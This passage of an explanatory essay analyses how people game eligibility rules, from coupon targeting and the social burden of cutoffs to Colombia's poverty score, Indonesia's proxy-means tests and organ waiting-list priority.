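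| 5 dollars for everyone | Guaranteed coupon | 6.875 | 100% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 10 dollars | Coupon with probability 0.75 | 5.703 | 37.5% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 10 dollars | Guaranteed coupon | 5.625 | 33.3% |
| Nothing (free reports) | No coupons | 5.000 | 0% |

These shares apply to a shop that sees only whether a cart has waited. A planner with a finer signal can lose much less. In Bong's example with two equally large groups, the best single cutoff keeps about 92 percent of the possible gain, even though one group can manipulate far more easily than the other. The people misclassified by this cutoff have fairly small treatment effects, whereas every always-buyer who gets a coupon costs the shop 5 dollars.

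### What customers spend on waiting

The table counts only the shop's profit. It leaves out what the always-buyers give up by waiting. If waiting carts get a coupon with probability $p$, always-buyers wait when their cost is below $5p$ dollars. Averaged over all customers, they spend

$$0.5\int_0^{5p}\frac{c}{10}\,dc = 0.625\,p^2.$$

Customers lose an average of 0.625 dollars each by waiting when the coupon is guaranteed, and about 0.35 dollars when it is given with a probability of 0.75. The guaranteed coupon also raises the shop's profit by 0.625 dollars per customer compared with giving no coupons. Customers therefore lose a dollar in waiting for every dollar the shop gains, compared with 50 cents under the lottery.

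Waiting is only part of the loss, and some customers come out ahead. Compared with perfect targeting, the gains and losses in dollars per customer are:

| Rule | Shop | Reluctant buyers | Always-buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed coupon, unequal costs | −1.25 | 0 | +0.63 | −0.63 |
| Probability of 0.75, unequal costs | −1.17 | −0.47 | +0.35 | −1.29 |
| No coupons, free reports | −1.88 | −1.88 | 0 | −3.75 |

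With a guaranteed coupon, half of what the shop loses goes to always-buyers and the other half is wasted on waiting. With the lottery, the total loss is larger because some reluctant buyers don't get a coupon.

The total loss is largest when manipulation is free, even though nobody spends anything on it. The shop stops offering coupons, so the reluctant buyers, who never manipulated anything, get none. Counting only the time and money people spend on manipulation would therefore miss the entire loss.

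The figures for reluctant buyers are upper limits because they use Munro's assumption that a reluctant buyer who uses a coupon gains the full 5 dollars. Someone who wouldn't pay the full price must gain less than that. The three totals stay in the same order even if reluctant buyers gain nothing.

### The cost of qualifying honestly

Reluctant buyers qualify for a coupon without any effort. When a planner raises a cutoff to keep manipulators out, though, some people whom the treatment would help have to pay to get over it. Milli and colleagues measure this cost with what they call the *social burden*. For each person who deserves a positive decision, they take the least that person would have to spend to get one, and then average:

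$$\text{social burden} = E\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c(x,x')\;\Big|\;y=1\Big].$$

Here $f(x')=1$ means that the rule accepts someone who shows $x'$, and $y=1$ means that the person deserves to be accepted.

The measure includes people who would have to spend more than the treatment is worth to them and so give up. This makes a large difference in Bong's two-group example, where members of one group will raise their scores by up to 0.90 and members of the other by only up to 0.35. The next table covers people with positive treatment effects, and its costs are shares of the treatment's private value:

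| Cutoff | Group | Social burden | Actual spending | Share who give up | Spending plus lost treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | Low-cost | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.10 |
| 0.625 | High-cost | 0.66 | 0.12 | 27.5% | 0.39 |
| 0.90 | Low-cost | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0% | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | High-cost | 1.98 | 0.12 | 55% | 0.67 |

When the cutoff rises from 0.625 to 0.90, twice as many deserving members of the high-cost group give up, but spending alone doesn't show this. Social burden does, but it overstates the loss, because nobody can lose more than the treatment is worth to them, and 1.98 is nearly twice that. The last column, which adds what people spend to the value of the treatment for those who go without, better measures how much worse off each group is.

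Milli and colleagues prove that if one group's costs are a fixed multiple $\kappa$ of the other's, and the deserving members of both groups start from the same scores, the gap between their social burdens is $\kappa-1$ times the burden on the low-cost group. Anything that raises the cutoff therefore widens the gap. In this example $\kappa$ is about 6.6, and the higher cutoff triples the gap, from 0.56 to 1.68. If we use the last column instead, the gap widens only from 0.29 to 0.37.

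The burden can also differ between groups that face the same costs, if the deserving members of one group start with lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A lender that raises its cutoff to guard against gaming therefore puts more of the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers. The size of that burden depends on what it costs to raise a score by one point. The researchers had to assume this cost, and tried a range of values, because the data didn't include it. Their results therefore support the direction of the effect but not any particular size.

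Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should usually choose a cutoff between the one that ignores manipulation and the most accurate one. One of their examples is an aid organisation after a natural disaster. The people who most need help may find it very hard to change the data the organisation sees, which is a reason not to set the cutoff too high. But the organisation also has to avoid wasting much aid on people who game the rule.

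They also give an argument for fixed-point rules, which in their model form a range that ends at the most accurate cutoff. A planner can therefore choose one that places less burden on deserving people and still have no reason to revise it. The cutoffs of 0.25 and 0.5 in the earlier example with a common cost are two such rules.

### When cheaper manipulation leaves both groups worse off

Lowering the costs that shut people out can leave them worse off. Hu and colleagues study a planner who has to use the same rule for two groups and can subsidise the one with higher costs. In some cases the subsidy benefits only the planner and leaves both groups worse off.

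A variation on Bong's example shows how this can happen. Suppose 80 percent of people are in the high-cost group, and free advice then makes manipulation as cheap for them as for everyone else. The average net gain per member, again as a share of the treatment's private value, changes like this:

| Situation | Best cutoff | Low-cost group | High-cost group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal costs | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
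| Free advice makes costs equal | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Nobody can manipulate | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Once everyone can raise their score by up to 0.90, the planner sets the cutoff at 0.90 and makes no mistakes. A few more members of the high-cost group now get the treatment. But those with natural scores between 0.46 and 0.90, who used to qualify without manipulation, now have to bear the cost of raising their scores. This added burden outweighs the group's benefit from lower manipulation costs because the group is so large that its own costs largely determine the cutoff. If the two groups were the same size, the high-cost group would gain.

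After the advice, both groups would be better off if nobody could manipulate their data. Hu and colleagues report the same for many of the cases in which a subsidy backfires.

These results come from models in which the researcher knows everyone's costs and natural scores. In real programmes, researchers usually have to infer manipulation from odd patterns in the data, and its effect on welfare is even harder to establish.

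### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia began using a national Census of the Poor to decide who could get social benefits. Municipal staff interviewed households about their homes, possessions, education and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, and later for other programmes.

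In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. The central government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials some time after July 1997. From 1998, far more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

The researchers rule out several explanations other than manipulation. The formula, which allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, doesn't produce a jump at 47 on its own. Colombia had a recession in 1999, but that would have lowered scores generally rather than created a jump exactly at the eligibility line. When the researchers applied the formula to ordinary household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to look poor, they found no jump.

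They also searched for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers. They found about 415,000 people with suspicious records, 97 percent of whom scored below 47, compared with only half of respondents in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. Their records had the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

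Evidence like this implicates officials more than families, although some families probably lied too. In most places the final score matches the recorded answers, so whoever cheated must have changed the answers rather than just typing in a lower score.

Officials seem to have had political motives. Before they had the formula, many municipalities carried out unusually large numbers of interviews around mayoral elections, when people often believed that an interview was enough to qualify. Once officials had the formula, the jump at 47 was larger where the previous election had been close. A one standard deviation increase in political competition was associated with a jump about 0.18 standard deviations larger. This relationship appeared only in the six months before an election, as we would expect if officials were lowering scores to win votes.

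A family's ability to game the rule therefore depended partly on where it lived, much as it depended on a student's school in the New York exams. Manipulation also cost the families little, at least in money, because an official did the work.

### From changed scores to lost welfare

Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, about a third of the number who should have qualified, at a cost of about 7 percent of the country's health and social security budget. This estimate is much less certain than the jump itself, and it is about seven times the number of people with suspicious records.

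Even if the 7 percent figure is right, it measures public money that went to people with altered scores, not lost welfare. Many of these people presumably benefited from health insurance. By Bong's identity, the effect on the planner's goal is the sum of the treatment effects for the people who got in, minus the cost of treating them.

Suppose insurance costs 60 per person and is worth 100 to someone who properly qualifies. The effect of letting in one more person then depends on how much the insurance is worth to them, and on whether they take someone else's place:

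| Value to the person who gets in | Effect if there is room for everyone | Effect if a properly qualified person loses a place |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | +20 | −20 |
| 60 | 0 | −40 |
| 20 | −40 | −80 |

The same three million changed scores could therefore have caused a welfare gain or a large loss. Camacho and Conover leave the question open. They write that manipulation may have raised welfare if the people who got in were really in need, in which case the country needed a better way to identify the poor. It was probably wasteful if officials chose people for their political connections.

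Manipulation also makes a programme's effect harder to measure. Researchers often estimate it by comparing people just below the cutoff with people just above it, since the two groups should otherwise be almost the same. In Colombia after 1998, the group just below the cutoff of 47 included people whom officials had put there. Camacho and Conover warn that such manipulation makes the comparison invalid, and in related work on newborns' health they find that ignoring manipulation can change the results.

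The study of New York's Regents exams is one of the few to estimate how manipulation affected the students who passed because of it, and it relied on reforms that ended the manipulation. Colombia also changed its system, starting a second census in 2003 with new questions and a secret formula. Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulating that census as well.

### Televisions in Indonesia

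People who want to look poor can hide what they own or go without it. Hiding a television is almost no burden, but going without one is a real sacrifice. If millions of families made that sacrifice, a poverty programme could do a lot of damage that its records wouldn't show. England and Scotland once taxed windows as a sign of wealth, and people responded by boarding them up.

Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, tested both responses in a nationwide experiment in Indonesia. Every three or four years, the government sends interviewers to poorer households to decide who should receive benefits, and the 2015 round covered 25 million households. Working with the government, the researchers randomly varied two questions across the country's 34 provinces. One asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms. The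 other, varied separately, asked about either active phone SIM cards or modern toilets.

The researchers then compared people's answers in a large national survey, which the government doesn't use to choose recipients, with sales of large flat-screen televisions. The sales figures came from a market research firm that covers 85 to 90 percent of that market.

About six months after the census, households in provinces with the television question were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report owning a flat-screen television. Only about 11 percent of households reported owning one, so this is a fall of 15 percent. Television sales didn't fall, though they would have had to drop by 61 percent to reduce ownership by 15 percent so quickly. The researchers conclude that at least 96 percent of the fall in reported ownership came from underreporting.

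That number overstates the precision of the sales evidence, because the firm supplied totals for only four groups of provinces. In the simplest analysis, the question about SIM cards appears to have raised television sales by about a fifth, which makes no sense as a response and suggests that chance differences between the groups are larger than the standard errors imply. In the analysis the researchers prefer, the effect is smaller and not statistically significant. The main conclusion doesn't depend on precise standard errors, though. The data would rule out a 61 percent drop in sales even if the standard error in the preferred analysis were five times as large.

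Reports about rooms, toilets and SIM cards didn't change. Interviewers can usually see rooms and toilets, and almost everyone has a phone, so admitting to one doesn't make a household look rich. Denying a television may also have seemed more worthwhile. The researchers estimate that if all four questions had counted towards eligibility, a false answer about a television would have raised many households' chances of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other questions.

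People chose the nearly free form of manipulation over the costly one. This wastes few resources but makes targeting less accurate, as in the coupon shop with free reports. The false answers may also do harm outside the programme, because Indonesia uses the same national survey to calculate its poverty rates. By March 2017, however, the difference in reported ownership had disappeared.

The experiment doesn't measure any loss from poor targeting. The government never used the added questions to decide who qualified, so the false answers about televisions couldn't have helped anyone qualify. The result also may not hold for simpler rules. Indonesia's formula is secret and uses dozens of characteristics, so a household can't tell how much a single possession matters. Banerjee and colleagues mention that the charity GiveDirectly originally chose recipients by whether they had a thatched roof.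 A family that knew this would have a much clearer reason to put off buying a metal roof.

### Organ waiting lists

Many transplant systems give priority to patients who are receiving intensive treatment, because they tend to be the sickest. This gives doctors a reason to treat other patients more aggressively than their condition requires. The unnecessary treatment can injure the patients it is supposed to help, and if it moves them up the list, someone else has to wait longer for an organ.

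In *Rationing through Classification*, Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer (2025) study how much priority for organs patients on intensive treatment should get. In their model, the treatment helps high-risk patients while they wait but harms low-risk ones. The planner can't see who is high-risk, so it reserves some organs for treated patients and gives the rest to untreated ones. A lottery decides who gets an organ within each group.

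To see what is at stake, suppose there are 30 organs for 100 patients, of whom 40 are high-risk. Score each patient's prospects from 0 to 1, where 1 means a transplant. Without one, a high-risk patient has prospects of 0.3 with intensive treatment and 0.1 without it, while a low-risk patient has 0.5 with it and 0.6 without it. If each patient or their doctor does what is best for that patient alone, the model gives these results:

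| Organs reserved for treated patients | Organs that go to high-risk patients | Low-risk patients treated needlessly | Sum of all patients' prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (no real priority) | 12 | 0 | 63.6 |
| About 16 (best rule) | About 16 | 0 | 64.7 |
| All 30 | 12 | 60 | 59.4 |
| All 30, if nobody responded | 30 | 0 | 69.0 |

Full priority would be ideal if nobody responded to it. Once people respond, it is worse than no priority, because every patient gets the treatment, 30 of them receive organs at random, and the treatment harms 60 people. The best rule reserves as many organs as possible without giving low-risk patients a reason to get the treatment, but in this example it achieves only a fifth of the possible gain.

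In reality, a transplant centre decides for many patients at once. If it treats a low-risk patient unnecessarily, that patient competes for organs with the centre's own high-risk patients. A centre with a large share of the patients bears more of this harm itself, so it has less reason to game the list, and the planner can safely reserve more organs for treated patients. Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer cite a 2018 study by Parker and colleagues that found more overtreatment of heart patients in regions with more competing centres, which fits this prediction.

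Concentration doesn't always help, because with only a few centres the model can produce what Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer call an "inversion", in which each centre treats some low-risk patients and withholds treatment from some high-risk ones. This happens if centres expect so few organs per treated patient that their high-risk patients have a better chance in the untreated group. Treating low-risk patients then leaves more organs for untreated high-risk patients. In their calculations, inversions occur when treatment does low-risk patients little harm, which is also when it is hardest to tell the two types apart.

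The burden may fall unevenly between regions as well as between patients. McMichael (2022), in *Stealing Organs?*, reports evidence of manipulative tactics in the American transplant system and argues that recent moves towards national organ sharing extend them. McMichael believes manipulated evidence helped to justify these changes, and proposes a law giving local patients priority to prevent organs from moving from poorer areas to wealthier ones. This argument concerns fairness between regions and doesn't settle whether national sharing saves more lives overall. To answer that, researchers would have to compare the years of life recipients gained from the organs with the years the patients who missed out would have gained from them.
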